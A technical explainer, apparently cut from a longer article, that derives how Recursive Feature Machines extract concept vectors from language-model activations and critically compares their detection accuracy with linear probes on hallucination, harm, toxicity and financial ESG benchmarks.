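Repeated reweighting favours solutions that use few directions. In *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) studied the loop with a linear predictor in place of the kernel and connected it to sparse recovery, a family of methods for finding solutions with few nonzero parts. This preference should help if a concept depends on a handful of directions, but it may hurt if the evidence for the concept is spread thinly over hundreds.

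Implementations differ in how strongly they reweight directions. Beaglehole and colleagues note in the xRFM paper that users typically multiply the data by the AGOP raised to the power 1/2 or 1/4. The power 1/2 has the same effect as using the AGOP itself as $M$ in the distance above. The power 1/4 is gentler. If two directions have average squared slopes of 100 and 1, it gives them weights of 10 and 1 in $M$ instead of 100 and 1. Implementations also keep the predictor from whichever round does best on validation data, which need not be the last.

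### From the matrix to concept vectors

The final AGOP for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B is a table with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 17 million numbers. Its eigenvectors summarise it. An eigenvector $v$ of length one satisfies $\text{AGOP}\, v = \lambda v$, and its eigenvalue has a simple meaning:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(v \cdot \nabla f(h_i)\right)^2$$

This is the average squared slope of the predictor along $v$. The top eigenvector is the direction that maximizes this average, the second maximizes it among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.

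The eigenvectors of the AGOP are the directions along which the prediction varies most. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore describe RFM as performing a "supervised" version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations themselves vary most. For a set of company reports, those directions may well reflect industry or length.

If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, with the same eigenvalue, and the software may return either. Both groups therefore project the training activations onto each vector and flip its sign if the projections correlate negatively with the labels. A higher projection is then associated with the presence of the concept, on average over the training texts.

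Each layer has its own activation space, so the procedure runs separately for every layer. Hazenoot and colleagues took the top five eigenvectors from each of 59 layers of Gemma-4-31B-it, for a total of 295 concept vectors for governance alone.

### A case where RFM gains nothing

Suppose that the activations have two columns and the predictor has learned the function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient is $(3,1)$ at every point, so each training text contributes the same table and the average is

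$$\text{AGOP} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, with an eigenvalue of 10. This is the direction of the weights, so linear regression would have found it directly. The other eigenvector, $(1,-3)/\sqrt{10}$, has an eigenvalue of 0 because moving in that direction leaves $f$ unchanged.

The same thing happens when the predictor applies a nonlinear function $g$ to one weighted sum, $f = g(w \cdot x)$, as logistic regression does to compute a probability. The gradient is then $g'(w \cdot x)\, w$. Its size can vary with $x$, but it always lies along $w$.

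In the earlier example with a noisy column and a steady one, the concept moved the activations along $(1,1)$, but the best detector was $(0.25, 4)$. A perfectly fitted nonlinear predictor would depend only on $(0.25, 4)$, so RFM's top eigenvector would be that direction scaled to length one. RFM would then recover what Haufe and colleagues call the filter, as a regression does, and not the pattern.

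### A case where the predictor succeeds and the projection fails

Now suppose there are three columns, each equal to $1$ or $-1$, and all eight combinations are equally common. The label is $x_1 x_2$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. Sincerity may work a little like this, because it depends on the combination of tone and result. Praise for a good result is usually sincere, and so is criticism of a bad one, but praise for a bad result often isn't.

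Linear regression gives all three columns a weight of zero here, because no column predicts the label by itself. For example, the label is positive half of the time whether $x_1$ is 1 or $-1$.

The gradient of $f = x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1, 0)$. Multiplying it by itself and averaging over the eight combinations gives

$$\text{AGOP} = \frac{1}{8}\sum \begin{pmatrix} x_2^2 & x_1x_2 & 0 \\ x_1x_2 & x_1^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

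The squares always equal 1, and the products $x_1x_2$ cancel out. The matrix correctly shows that the first two columns matter and the third does not. RFM has found the right plane, which linear regression could not do.

But a projection onto a direction in this plane still doesn't predict the label. The projection onto $(1,0,0)$ is $x_1$, which has an AUC of 0.5. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives scores of $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ to the texts with a positive label and 0 to all the others. Its AUC is also 0.5, because half of the positive texts score above the negative ones and half score below. Every direction in the plane has zero correlation with the label, so the rule for choosing signs can't determine a sign. The choice of the top eigenvector is also arbitrary, since all directions in the plane have the same eigenvalue.

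This calculation uses the exact function, which a fitted predictor only approximates. If we fit a Laplace kernel with a bandwidth of 2 to all eight combinations, the diagonal of the first AGOP is proportional to $(1, 1, 0.23)$, so the irrelevant column already counts for much less than the other two. If we rescale the matrix so that its largest entry is 1 and repeat the loop, the last entry rises to 0.32 and then 0.34. More rounds make the result slightly worse in this small example, which shows why choosing the round on validation data is sensible.

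A direction that would make a good linear score can rank below directions with larger eigenvalues. For the function $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with the same inputs, the diagonal of the AGOP is $(1,4,4)$. The top two eigenvectors lie in the plane of $x_2$ and $x_3$, where no projection correlates with $f$. $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.45 with $f$, but its direction ranks third. The AGOP ranks directions by how much the nonlinear predictor responds to them, not by how well they separate the classes. Hazenoot and colleagues describe the first concept vector as the one that separates the classes most strongly, which holds when the predictor depends on one weighted sum but can fail otherwise.

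### Predictor, concept vectors and score

A result reported for "RFM" may be about the nonlinear predictor, the concept vectors extracted from it, or a score computed with those vectors. We need to distinguish these because, in the example with $x_1x_2$, the predictor can classify every text correctly and the vectors span the right plane, but the simplest score is no better than guessing.

A projection onto a concept vector is a weighted sum, just like the score of a linear probe. It doesn't keep the curve of the predictor, so any advantage of the curved predictor must come from a better choice of weights. This is still true when several projections are added up, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

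| Score | Linear in the activation? | Can it predict $x_1x_2$? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear predictor, $f(h)$ | no | yes |
| Projection onto one concept vector | yes | no |
| Weighted sum of several projections | yes | no |
| Second nonlinear predictor, fitted to the projections onto both vectors | no | yes |

The last row describes how to recover what the projection loses. Projecting onto both vectors preserves $x_1$ and $x_2$, so another kernel machine can learn their product from two numbers per text.

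### Two ways to turn the vectors into a score

Beaglehole and colleagues train a second predictor on the projections, which they call an aggregator. They project each layer's activation onto its top $m$ concept vectors and put all the results into one list:

$$b = (c_{1,1}\cdot h_1,\ \dots,\ c_{1,m} \cdot h_1,\ \dots,\ c_{L,m} \cdot h_L)$$

With 32 layers and two vectors per layer, each text becomes 64 numbers. The aggregator learns from labelled texts how to turn these numbers into a prediction. The published algorithm trains the aggregator on validation texts that were not used to train the layers' predictors, for the same reason that the stacked linear probe uses out-of-fold scores.

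They tried linear regression and another RFM as aggregators. Linear regression can give useful layers large weights and ignore the rest, but the final score is still a weighted sum of activations. An RFM aggregator can combine the projections nonlinearly, within and across layers. They used one to six vectors per layer, depending on the dataset, but only the top one when the aggregator was linear regression.

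Hazenoot and colleagues left out this second training stage. They computed the cosine similarity between a sentence's activation and each concept vector, and averaged over all $L$ layers and the top $N = 5$ vectors:

$$s = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{c_{\ell,n}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

They also reported the score from the first vector alone. In both cases, they used the 500 validation sentences only to choose the threshold between "yes" and "no" and, during development, to pick the prompt template.

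The untrained average weights every layer equally, even if the concept vectors from some layers are nearly useless. It also gives the fifth vector the same weight as the first, however much smaller its eigenvalue is. Within a layer, averaging the five cosines amounts to projecting onto the sum of the five vectors, so the method reduces a five-dimensional space to a single direction.

In the example with $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, the second eigenvector carries no information about $f$, and its sign depends only on chance in the training sample. Adding it to the first eigenvector gives a direction proportional to $(2,-1)$ or $(1,2)$, each 45 degrees away from the correct one. If the two columns are independent and have the same variance, this lowers the correlation between the score and $f$ from 1 to 0.71.

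The signs of the vectors also matter more for the untrained average than for a trained aggregator. If two layers have equally good concept vectors with opposite signs, their cosines cancel in the average, but a trained aggregator can learn a negative weight for one of them. That is why Beaglehole and colleagues say that the sign only matters for steering, where adding a vector with the wrong sign would push the model away from the concept.

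The raw cosines are hard to interpret by themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B on environmental sentences, the first vector's score has a mean of $-0.035$ and a standard deviation of 0.019. These values are small, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The score still separates the two classes well, with an AUC of 0.962. The activations apparently share a large component that has little to do with the concept, and the concept appears as small differences around a common value. A negative cosine is therefore not evidence that a sentence is unrelated to the environment.

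### Settings and computing cost

An RFM user has to choose the bandwidth, the ridge penalty, the number of rounds and the number of vectors to keep. Beaglehole and colleagues used held-out data to choose among six bandwidths between 0.2 and 1,000 and five penalties between 0.001 and 10. They ran eight rounds per layer and four for an RFM aggregator, but three per layer in a six-class task.

Trying all 30 combinations of bandwidth and penalty for eight rounds takes 240 fits per layer, or 7,680 for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit is quick when there are few labelled prompts, and the researchers report using as few as 64 for a concept. They ran the experiments with 8- and 9-billion-parameter models on a single A40 or A100 graphics card.

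The amount of computation grows faster than the square of the number of training texts, because the kernel compares every text with every other one. Beaglehole and colleagues designed xRFM to avoid this on large datasets. It fits a predictor to a sample for one round, takes the top eigenvector, and splits the data at the median projection onto it. It repeats this until each part has at most a set number of examples, typically 60,000, and then trains a separate RFM on each part. The ESG study's training set of 1,000 sentences is far below that limit, so xRFM doesn't split the data and trains a single RFM per layer.

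xRFM can also keep only the diagonal of the AGOP. This suits tables in which each column has its own meaning, such as age or income. It would be a poor choice for extracting concept vectors, because each eigenvector of a diagonal matrix generally has a nonzero entry for only one column, and we have no reason to expect one column of an activation to represent governance.

In the ESG study, the median time per model and topic on three to five consumer graphics cards was 12.0 minutes for RFM and 43.4 minutes for the linear probe. On one H100, a much faster card, an RFM run with an 8-billion-parameter model took under four minutes and a probe run took about five. The probe's time includes nested cross-validation, which fits hundreds of ridge classifiers, whereas RFM trained on a single split of the data, so these times don't show that a kernel machine is faster to fit than a linear probe.

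### Learning from graded labels

Kernel ridge regression can use any numbers as labels, so the list $y$ in the formula for the weights can hold human ratings of how much of a concept a text contains instead of yes-or-no labels. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The gradients now describe how the predicted rating changes, and the eigenvectors give the directions that affect it most.

Beaglehole and colleagues trained RFM on graded labels using Amazon reviews of household appliances. They placed each review in a prompt that asked for a rating out of 5, and trained RFM to predict the customer's actual rating from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They then used the vectors to steer the models towards more positive or negative reviews. They present learning from graded values as an advantage over logistic regression, difference in means and their form of principal component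 analysis, which all need separate classes. Linear regression shares this advantage because it also accepts numerical labels. Comparing RFM with ridge regression on graded labels would be a fair test of whether the curved predictor helps.

Graded labels train both methods to distinguish a text that mentions a concept once from one that discusses it throughout. With RFM, though, the score can lose some of this information even when the predictor has captured it. A concept vector has length one, so a projection onto it is not in units of stars, and getting a rating requires fitting a further conversion. The projection may also rank reviews in the wrong order. For example, three-star reviews might have a recognisable style that mixes praise and complaints. If the predictor responds strongly to that style, the AGOP may include a direction along which reviews in the middle score highest and both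 extremes score low. The predictor could use this direction to estimate the rating correctly, but a projection onto it would not rise with the number of stars.

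## What did the developers of the RFM method find when they compared it with linear probes?

In February 2025, Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM with linear and logistic regression as detectors of hallucinated, harmful, toxic and untruthful content. RFM's directions did slightly better than linear regression's on most benchmarks, but worse on toxicity. Combining layers helped more, on average, than replacing linear regression with RFM.

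### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Text | What the detector has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A question and an answer | Is the answer hallucinated? |
| HaluEval, general | A query and a response | Is the response hallucinated? |
| FAVA | A passage | Does it contain at least one hallucination? |
| HaluEval-Wild | A query likely to induce a hallucination | Which of six types of query is it? |
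| AgentHarm | A request to an AI agent | Would it be harmful to carry out? |
| ToxicChat | A user's message to a chatbot | Is it toxic? |
| TruthGen | A statement | Is it true? |

HaluEval appears twice because the researchers used its general version to test whether directions learned from questions and answers could also detect hallucinations in responses to general queries.

They ran all seven benchmarks on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the last three on Llama-3.3-70B as well, for a total of 17 combinations of benchmark and model. The benchmarks all test whether a concept is present or which category a text belongs to, so the results below don't measure concept strength.

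### Eight detectors

The researchers trained RFM, linear regression and logistic regression on every layer. Three of their detectors use only the best layer. The other five combine all layers with a trained aggregator. Each of their names gives the method that finds the directions, then the aggregator: RFM/RFM, RFM/linear, linear/RFM, linear/linear and logistic/logistic.

The three methods were not tuned equally. RFM was tuned over 30 combinations of bandwidth and penalty, and linear regression over 11 penalties, while logistic regression ran with the default settings of a standard software library. The results for logistic regression were erratic. With Llama-3.1-8B, logistic/logistic had an F1 of only .355 on FAVA, compared with .620 for linear/linear. On HaluEval, however, its accuracy was 93.5%, almost as high as RFM/RFM's 93.8%. With Gemma-2-9B it was the best detector on HaluEval, at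 92.4%. Tuning the penalty might have made logistic regression a stronger competitor.

Linear regression may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers extracted all concept vectors without a constant term. They found that including one made the vectors worse for steering, so they added it only afterwards, for detection. Without a constant, a linear regression has to use its weights to fit the average label as well as the differences between texts. The Laplace kernel in RFM depends only on distances between activations, so an offset shared by all activations doesn't affect it. The researchers didn't test how much this mattered.

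### Holding the aggregator fixed

The clearest comparison of the directions is between RFM/linear and linear/linear. Both detectors use one direction per layer and a linear aggregator, so both scores are weighted sums of the same activations. The table lists their F1 scores, with RFM directions first and linear-regression directions second.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
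|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | .938 / .931 | .904 / .896 | – |
| HaluEval, general | .721 / .711 | .721 / .695 | – |
| FAVA | .652 / .620 | .597 / .580 | – |
| HaluEval-Wild | .619 / .619 | .636 / .545 | – |
| AgentHarm | .815 / .798 | .788 / .725 | .847 / .825 |
| ToxicChat | .645 / .687 | .705 / .710 | .733 / .754 |
| TruthGen | .890 / .884 | .888 / .885 | .905 / .906 |

RFM directions have the higher F1 in 12 of the 17 pairs and the lower F1 in four, with one tie. The median difference is .008 in RFM's favour. Whether a difference of that size is meaningful depends on the benchmark.

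RFM directions are probably more accurate than linear ones on HaluEval. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 93.7% for RFM directions and 92.9% for linear ones. This improvement is small but fairly convincing, because the results varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between random splits of the data and each test set contained thousands of examples.

The results on FAVA are much noisier. Accuracy was 68.4% against 66.1%, with a spread of about 4 points for each detector. The researchers averaged over 20 random splits with 100 test passages each, so the gap is about two passages per test set. We can't tell from the overlapping spreads whether the gap is due to chance. If both detectors were tested on the same splits, a difficult split would lower both scores and leave the difference fairly stable. To judge the gap, we would need the spread of that difference, which the paper doesn't give.

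HaluEval-Wild has only 50 queries in each test set, so each query is worth 2 points of accuracy. The largest gap in the table is on this benchmark, where Gemma-2-9B has an accuracy of 65.9% with RFM directions and 55.8% with linear ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two detectors tie exactly, at an accuracy of 63.7 ± 8.6% and an F1 of .619 ± .077. Linear/RFM and logistic/logistic also share all four of their figures on this benchmark. Different methods can make identical predictions, but a copying error seems at least as likely, so I would not count the tie as evidence that the directions are equally good.

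For AgentHarm, the researchers used one fixed test set and report no spread. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/352, so we can work out how many prompts each difference involves. With Llama-3.1-8B, RFM/linear classified 289 of 352 prompts correctly and linear/linear classified 282. The difference is only four prompts with the 70B model and 21 with Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma difference would be hard to attribute to chance unless the two detectors disagreed on more than about 115 prompts.

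### Why is ToxicChat different?

Linear directions did better on ToxicChat with all three models. The differences in accuracy are tiny (96.2% against 95.9% with Llama-3.1-8B) because most messages aren't toxic. LAT, an older method that finds a direction by principal component analysis, reached 92.6% accuracy on that model with an F1 of only .160, which is possible only if at most about 8% of the test messages are toxic. F1 is therefore more informative here, and linear directions scored higher on it by .042, .005 and .021. With the 8B model, however, the F1 of RFM/linear varied by .033 between training splits, so that gap isn't reliable either.

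The paper offers no explanation. One possibility is that the AGOP averages gradients over all training texts, so when toxic messages are rare, the directions depend mostly on the predictor's behaviour around ordinary messages. This could only be part of the explanation, because linear regression also learns from an unbalanced dataset.

A nonlinear aggregator removed most of the RFM directions' disadvantage. With RFM as the aggregator, RFM directions had F1 scores of .722, .705 and .751 on the 8B, 9B and 70B models, compared with .729, .701 and .749 for linear directions. On the 8B model, changing the aggregator raised F1 by .077 for RFM directions and .042 for linear ones. In this case, nonlinearity helped more in combining the projections than in finding the directions.

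But nonlinear aggregation did not generally improve results. RFM/RFM had a higher F1 than RFM/linear in six of the 17 combinations and a lower one in nine, even though it could use more than one direction per layer on most benchmarks. It did especially badly on AgentHarm with Llama-3.1-8B, where its F1 was .689, compared with .815 for RFM/linear. The researchers took both their training and validation prompts for AgentHarm from the benchmark's own validation set. If the two sets overlapped, the aggregator would have given too much weight to layers that overfit, and a flexible aggregator is more prone to this error.

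### How much comes from combining layers?

A comparison of RFM/linear with an ordinary single-layer probe changes two things at once. We can separate them by averaging the paper's F1 scores over the 17 combinations:

| Source of directions | Best single layer | All layers, linear aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | .724 | .751 |
| RFM | .740 | .765 |

Using all layers instead of one adds .027 for linear regression and .025 for RFM. Using RFM instead of linear regression adds .015 with a single layer and .014 with all layers.

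These averages mix easy and hard benchmarks, and one result has a large effect on them. On AgentHarm with the 70B model, the best single layer gave an F1 of .669 with linear regression and .850 with RFM. Linear regression reached .825 when it used all layers, which suggests that the chosen layer was a poor choice and that the activations as a whole contained the information in linear form. Without this case, RFM's average lead with a single layer is only .005.

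On the general version of HaluEval, for example, the best single-layer linear regression for Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 78.6%. Combining the layers raised it to 84.0%, and replacing linear regression with RFM raised it to 84.6%. Part of the gain from combining layers may come from extra training on text like that in the test. The directions came from questions and answers, while the aggregator learned from labelled responses to general queries, so it could give more weight to the layers whose directions transferred well.

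Combining layers did not always help. On HaluEval-Wild with Llama-3.1-8B, single-layer RFM reached 70.2%, while none of the five aggregated detectors got above 66.7%. The researchers had 250 validation queries to train an aggregator for six categories. RFM/RFM used six directions from each of 32 layers, which gave it 192 numbers per query, so it may have had too few examples to learn from.

### Was RFM always part of the best detector?

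Beaglehole and colleagues state that, among methods that use activations, the best detector on every hallucination dataset included RFM. This is correct for Llama-3.1-8B, and also if one takes the best result from either model. But four of the eight supervised detectors include RFM, so a detector with RFM would win about half the time even if all eight were equally good.

A detector that used RFM had the highest F1 of the eight detectors in 13 of the 17 combinations of dataset and model. We would expect eight or nine by chance, but the combinations aren't independent, since the same texts recur with different models. In the other four, logistic regression came first on HaluEval and HaluEval-Wild with Gemma-2-9B, and linear/linear came first on ToxicChat with both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B.

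In one of the 13 cases, ToxicChat with Llama-3.1-8B, the best method was linear/RFM, with an F1 of .729. It found the directions with linear probes and used RFM only to aggregate them, so this result supports nonlinear aggregation of ordinary linear probes.

RFM can also be part of the best-scoring detector without beating the alternatives by much. On HaluEval-Wild with Llama-3.1-8B, single-layer RFM beat single-layer linear regression by 1.6 points, which is less than one query in a test set of 50. When researchers pick the best of eight noisy results after seeing the test scores, the best score also tends to be a little too high, so a user who has to choose one detector in advance can't expect to match the best entry in every column.

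### Trained detectors against prompted models

The researchers also asked models directly, with output randomness turned off, whether the answer to a question was factual (for HaluEval) and whether a request would be harmful for an agent to execute (for AgentHarm). They asked both the model whose activations they used and GPT-4o, a leading model in early 2025 that is now several generations old.

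On HaluEval, Llama-3.1-8B's own answers were 60.0% accurate and GPT-4o's were 65.2%, while the RFM/linear detector on Llama's activations reached 93.7%. The linear/linear detector reached 92.9%, so nearly all of this advantage was available without RFM. On the general version, where the directions had to transfer, Llama's own answers were 76.8% accurate and the RFM/linear detector's were 84.6%. The detector's advantage over Llama's own answers fell from 34 points to 8, which may mean that part of what the detectors learned on HaluEval was specific to how its made-up answers are written.

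Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that detection from activations is "invariably better" than asking the base model, but this isn't true of every detector. On FAVA with Gemma-2-9B, the model's own answers were 64.5% accurate, compared with 62.6% for RFM/linear, although the detector had the higher F1. GPT-4o's F1 was close to the best detector's on both FAVA and TruthGen. On FAVA, it scored .660 against the detector's .652, though its accuracy was lower. On TruthGen, it scored .899, above every detector built on the two smaller models and slightly below the best one on the 70B model, which scored .909. The researchers note that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on TruthGen because earlier GPT models wrote many of its statements.

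On AgentHarm, GPT-4o had an F1 of only .127 and an accuracy of 53.1%, which together imply that it correctly flagged just 12 harmful requests. A model that answers "no" to almost everything may be unable to recognise harm, or it may apply a stricter definition of harm than the people who labelled the dataset. Accuracy and F1 can't distinguish these explanations because both depend on the model's threshold for answering "yes". The trained detectors learned their threshold from labelled examples, which the prompted models did not get. An AUC computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would have been a fairer comparison.

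Some of the judge figures also need checking. GPT-4o has exactly the same accuracy, F1 and spreads on both versions of HaluEval, although the texts are different. For Gemma-2-9B's own answers on TruthGen, the paper gives an accuracy of 51.9% and an F1 of .887, but F1 can be at most about .68 with that accuracy.

ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier fine-tuned specifically for ToxicChat, had an F1 of .772, higher than any activation-based detector. The best of those detectors, linear/linear on the 70B model, did not use RFM. Its F1 of .754 is close for a method that leaves the language model unchanged.

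### The later version and the 512 concepts

All the benchmark figures above come from the first version of the paper, from February 2025. The researchers revised it in May 2025, and MIT News reported its publication in *Science* in February 2026. The published title is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the researchers worked with 512 concepts in five classes and found that newer, larger models were easier to steer.

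The 512 concepts cover a much broader range than the seven benchmarks, but the researchers used them to test steering. We can't infer from successful steering how accurately the same vector would detect the concept in text, or whether a linear probe's vector would do better.

The published article also retains the broader conclusion that models "know more than they express in responses," as quoted by UC San Diego. The detection results support a version of this claim, since simple predictors trained on a model's activations often classified texts better than the model's own answers did. The support is about as strong when the predictors use linear regression as when they use RFM.

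In April 2026, Hsu and colleagues, who include three of the developers of RFM, tested monitoring again on 11 tasks and found that directions from probes were reliable detectors. Some of their labelled prompts are easy to tell apart. In the programming task, for example, the prompts with the concept ask for a solution in C++ and those without it ask for one in Python, so a search for the name of the language could separate them. High accuracy on such a task confirms that a direction tracks the concept, but it leaves little room for RFM to do better than a linear probe.

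## Why did linear probes win in an independent test on financial text?

Hazenoot and colleagues, who had no part in developing RFM, compared it with linear probes on sentences from company reports and news articles. On the same test sentences, the probe was more accurate than the first RFM vector for all four models and all three topics, by 4.3 percentage points on average. Prompt templates and token pooling don't explain this lead. A more likely cause is that the probe learned how much weight to give each layer, while the RFM score weighted all layers equally. However, the study doesn't separate the effect of layer weighting from the quality of the vectors.

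The result surprised the researchers. In the bachelor's thesis that preceded the paper, *Measuring ESG Content in Financial Text with Frozen LLM Activations*, Hazenoot (2026) had predicted that RFM would be the strongest activation-based method.

### The sentences and the models

Schimanski and colleagues published the data in 2024. They drew one dataset of 2,000 sentences for each of the three topics from a corpus of 13.8 million. The three datasets share 1,000 sentences. Of the remaining 1,000 in each, 500 contain a keyword for the topic and 500 were chosen without a keyword filter. Three expert annotators labelled every sentence using a common rubric.

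| Topic | Sentences labelled "yes" | Unanimous labels | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 658 | 89.8% | 67.1% |
| Social | 804 | 92.3% | 59.8% |
| Governance | 538 | 87.0% | 73.1% |

The four frozen models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-it. For each topic, both methods trained on the same 1,000 sentences and classified the same 500 test sentences. The other 500 were for validation. The researchers also cross-validated the probe on all 2,000 sentences to compare it with methods that others had evaluated that way.

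### The lead on identical sentences

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the probe, the first RFM vector and the model's own yes-or-no answer, in that order.

| Model | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8 / 89.4 / 86.4 | 89.6 / 85.2 / 82.2 | 87.6 / 84.2 / 82.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 95.2 / 89.2 / 92.0 | 91.0 / 81.8 / 83.6 | 86.6 / 82.4 / 84.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 94.2 / 93.6 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 85.4 / 81.0 | 86.8 / 84.6 / 80.0 |
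| Gemma-4-31B-it | 94.2 / 93.6 / 93.0 | 89.0 / 86.8 / 80.4 | 86.0 / 77.0 / 75.6 |

The test has 500 sentences, so each one counts for 0.2 points. The probe's lead over RFM ranges from three sentences (on environmental text with the two largest models) to 46 (on social text with Qwen-3-8B).

The researchers resampled the test sentences 10,000 times, using the same resamples for both methods, to see which leads could be due to chance. They also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The probe's lead in accuracy was significant in five of the twelve cases. Its lead in AUC, which uses the whole ranking of the sentences and is less noisy, was significant in eight. The probe had the higher AUC in eleven cases and trailed by only 0.002 in the twelfth.

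Linear probes led in all twelve cases, but the cases overlap, which makes the result less conclusive. The four models classified the same sentences, and the three datasets share half of theirs, so an unusual set of sentences could favour the same method several times. Still, the lead is large and consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

One RFM result is suspiciously poor. On governance, the first vector from Gemma-4-31B-it was 77.0% accurate, while always answering "no" would have scored 75.2% on these test sentences. The first version of the paper reported an AUC of 0.870 for the same model, topic and vector, but the revised version reported 0.811. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so something else must have changed, perhaps the template. This case has little effect on the overall result, because the probe's average lead is still 3.9 points without it.

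The choice of language model affected the probe's accuracy much less than RFM's. On governance, for example, the probe's accuracy varied by 1.6 points between models, while the first RFM vector's varied by 7.6. Larger models did not consistently improve the probe's accuracy, so an 8-billion-parameter model was sufficient for this task.

### The model's own answer and other baselines

The probe was also more accurate than the model's own answer in all twelve cases, by 6.1 points on average, and the difference was significant in nine. The first RFM vector was more accurate than the model's own answer in nine cases, but less accurate on all three topics with Qwen-3-8B.

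Part of this advantage probably comes from the labelled examples the probe was trained on, which show how the annotators apply each label. When the researchers asked Gemma-4-31B-it about governance, it answered "yes" for about 200 of the 500 test sentences, although only 124 had that label. The annotators seem to have used a narrower definition than the model. For instance, they did not label "The Board of Directors of the Company consists of eight directors" as governance.

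The probe also ranked the sentences better than the model's own answers did. Its AUC was higher in every case, by 0.046 on average, so a different threshold would not close the gap. This is consistent with activations containing information that the answers leave out, but a fairer test would give the prompted model labelled examples too.

The remaining baselines don't use the four models' activations. The next table compares them with the best cross-validated probe for each topic.

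| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 77.1% | 67.0% | 74.1% |
| Topic model with 25 topics | 77.7% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| TF-IDF | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Best linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | about 86.4% |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

When the word list flagged a sentence as environmental, it was usually right (precision 0.958), but it found fewer than a third of the environmental sentences. TF-IDF represents a sentence by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to terms that are rare in the corpus. A logistic regression then learns which terms predict the label. On governance, this method had an AUC of 0.894, higher than every RFM score in the study, although it trained on 1,600 sentences at a time and RFM trained on 1,000.

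The embedding model is the probes' strongest competitor. It did about as well as the best probe on environmental and social sentences. Its lower accuracy on governance comes mostly from a threshold that flags too many sentences. Its recall was 0.833 and its precision 0.653, so it flagged nearly 690 sentences when only 538 had the label. Its AUC was 0.918, slightly above the 0.90 to 0.91 of the main probes for the four language models on the test sentences. The embedding baseline is also similar to a probe, because it is a logistic regression on vectors from Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, which belongs to the same family as two of those language models.

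The best fine-tuned classifiers beat the best probe by 0.6 points on environmental sentences, 1.2 on social ones and 3.3 on governance ones. These figures come from the original publication by Schimanski and colleagues, who started from language models already trained on text in the field. The probe's scores may be slightly too high because they are the best of twelve combinations of model and pooling method.

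### How many labels does the probe need?

Hazenoot and colleagues also trained the probe on random subsets of the 1,000 training sentences. Averaged over the four models, its accuracy on the test sentences was as follows:

| Method | Labels | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100 | 91.1% | 86.5% | 81.3% |
| Probe | 250 | 92.8% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| Probe | 500 | 93.7% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
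| Probe | 1,000 | 94.4% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| First RFM vector | 1,000 | 91.5% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Model's own answer | none | 90.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |

With 100 labels, the probe averaged 86.3% accuracy over all three topics, about the same as the first RFM vector with 1,000 labels (86.1%). The researchers didn't train RFM on smaller subsets, so we don't know whether it also gets most of its accuracy from the first 100 labels.

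A user with only 100 labelled sentences should expect somewhat lower accuracy than the table suggests, because the researchers used many more labelled sentences to choose the template and the pooling method. Someone who labels 100 sentences for a new concept would have to make these choices with the same 100 sentences or without evidence.

Increasing the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 still raised accuracy on the harder topics, by 1.5 points for governance sentences and 0.7 points for environmental ones.

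### Does the threshold explain the lead?

RFM's threshold came from the validation sentences, so it may not have suited the test sentences. The researchers therefore also calculated RFM's accuracy with the best possible threshold for the test sentences, although a user could not know that threshold in advance.

On average, the first vector did 1.2 points worse with the validation threshold than with the best possible one. The difference was 0.5 points on environmental sentences, 1.2 on social ones and 2.0 on governance ones. A threshold chosen on one sample is less reliable on another when the scores of the two classes overlap, as they do for governance.

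A threshold that is too strict can lower F1 more than accuracy. With the mean of five vectors from Qwen-3-8B, the validation threshold for governance gave an accuracy of 80.2%, only 2.6 points below the best possible. But F1 fell from 0.659 to 0.407, because the stricter threshold flagged only 43 sentences, including 34 of the 124 about governance.

The first RFM vector would not have beaten the probe in any of the twelve cases, even with the best possible threshold for each test set. It would have tied once, on environmental sentences with Qwen-3-14B. The probe's average lead would have fallen from 4.3 points to 3.1, so the choice of threshold accounts for about a quarter of the lead.

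### Did RFM just get worse prompt templates?

In ten of the twelve cases, the probe and RFM used different prompt templates. The probe may have had a small advantage because the researchers chose its templates using all 2,000 sentences, including the 500 test sentences, but chose RFM's using only the validation sentences.

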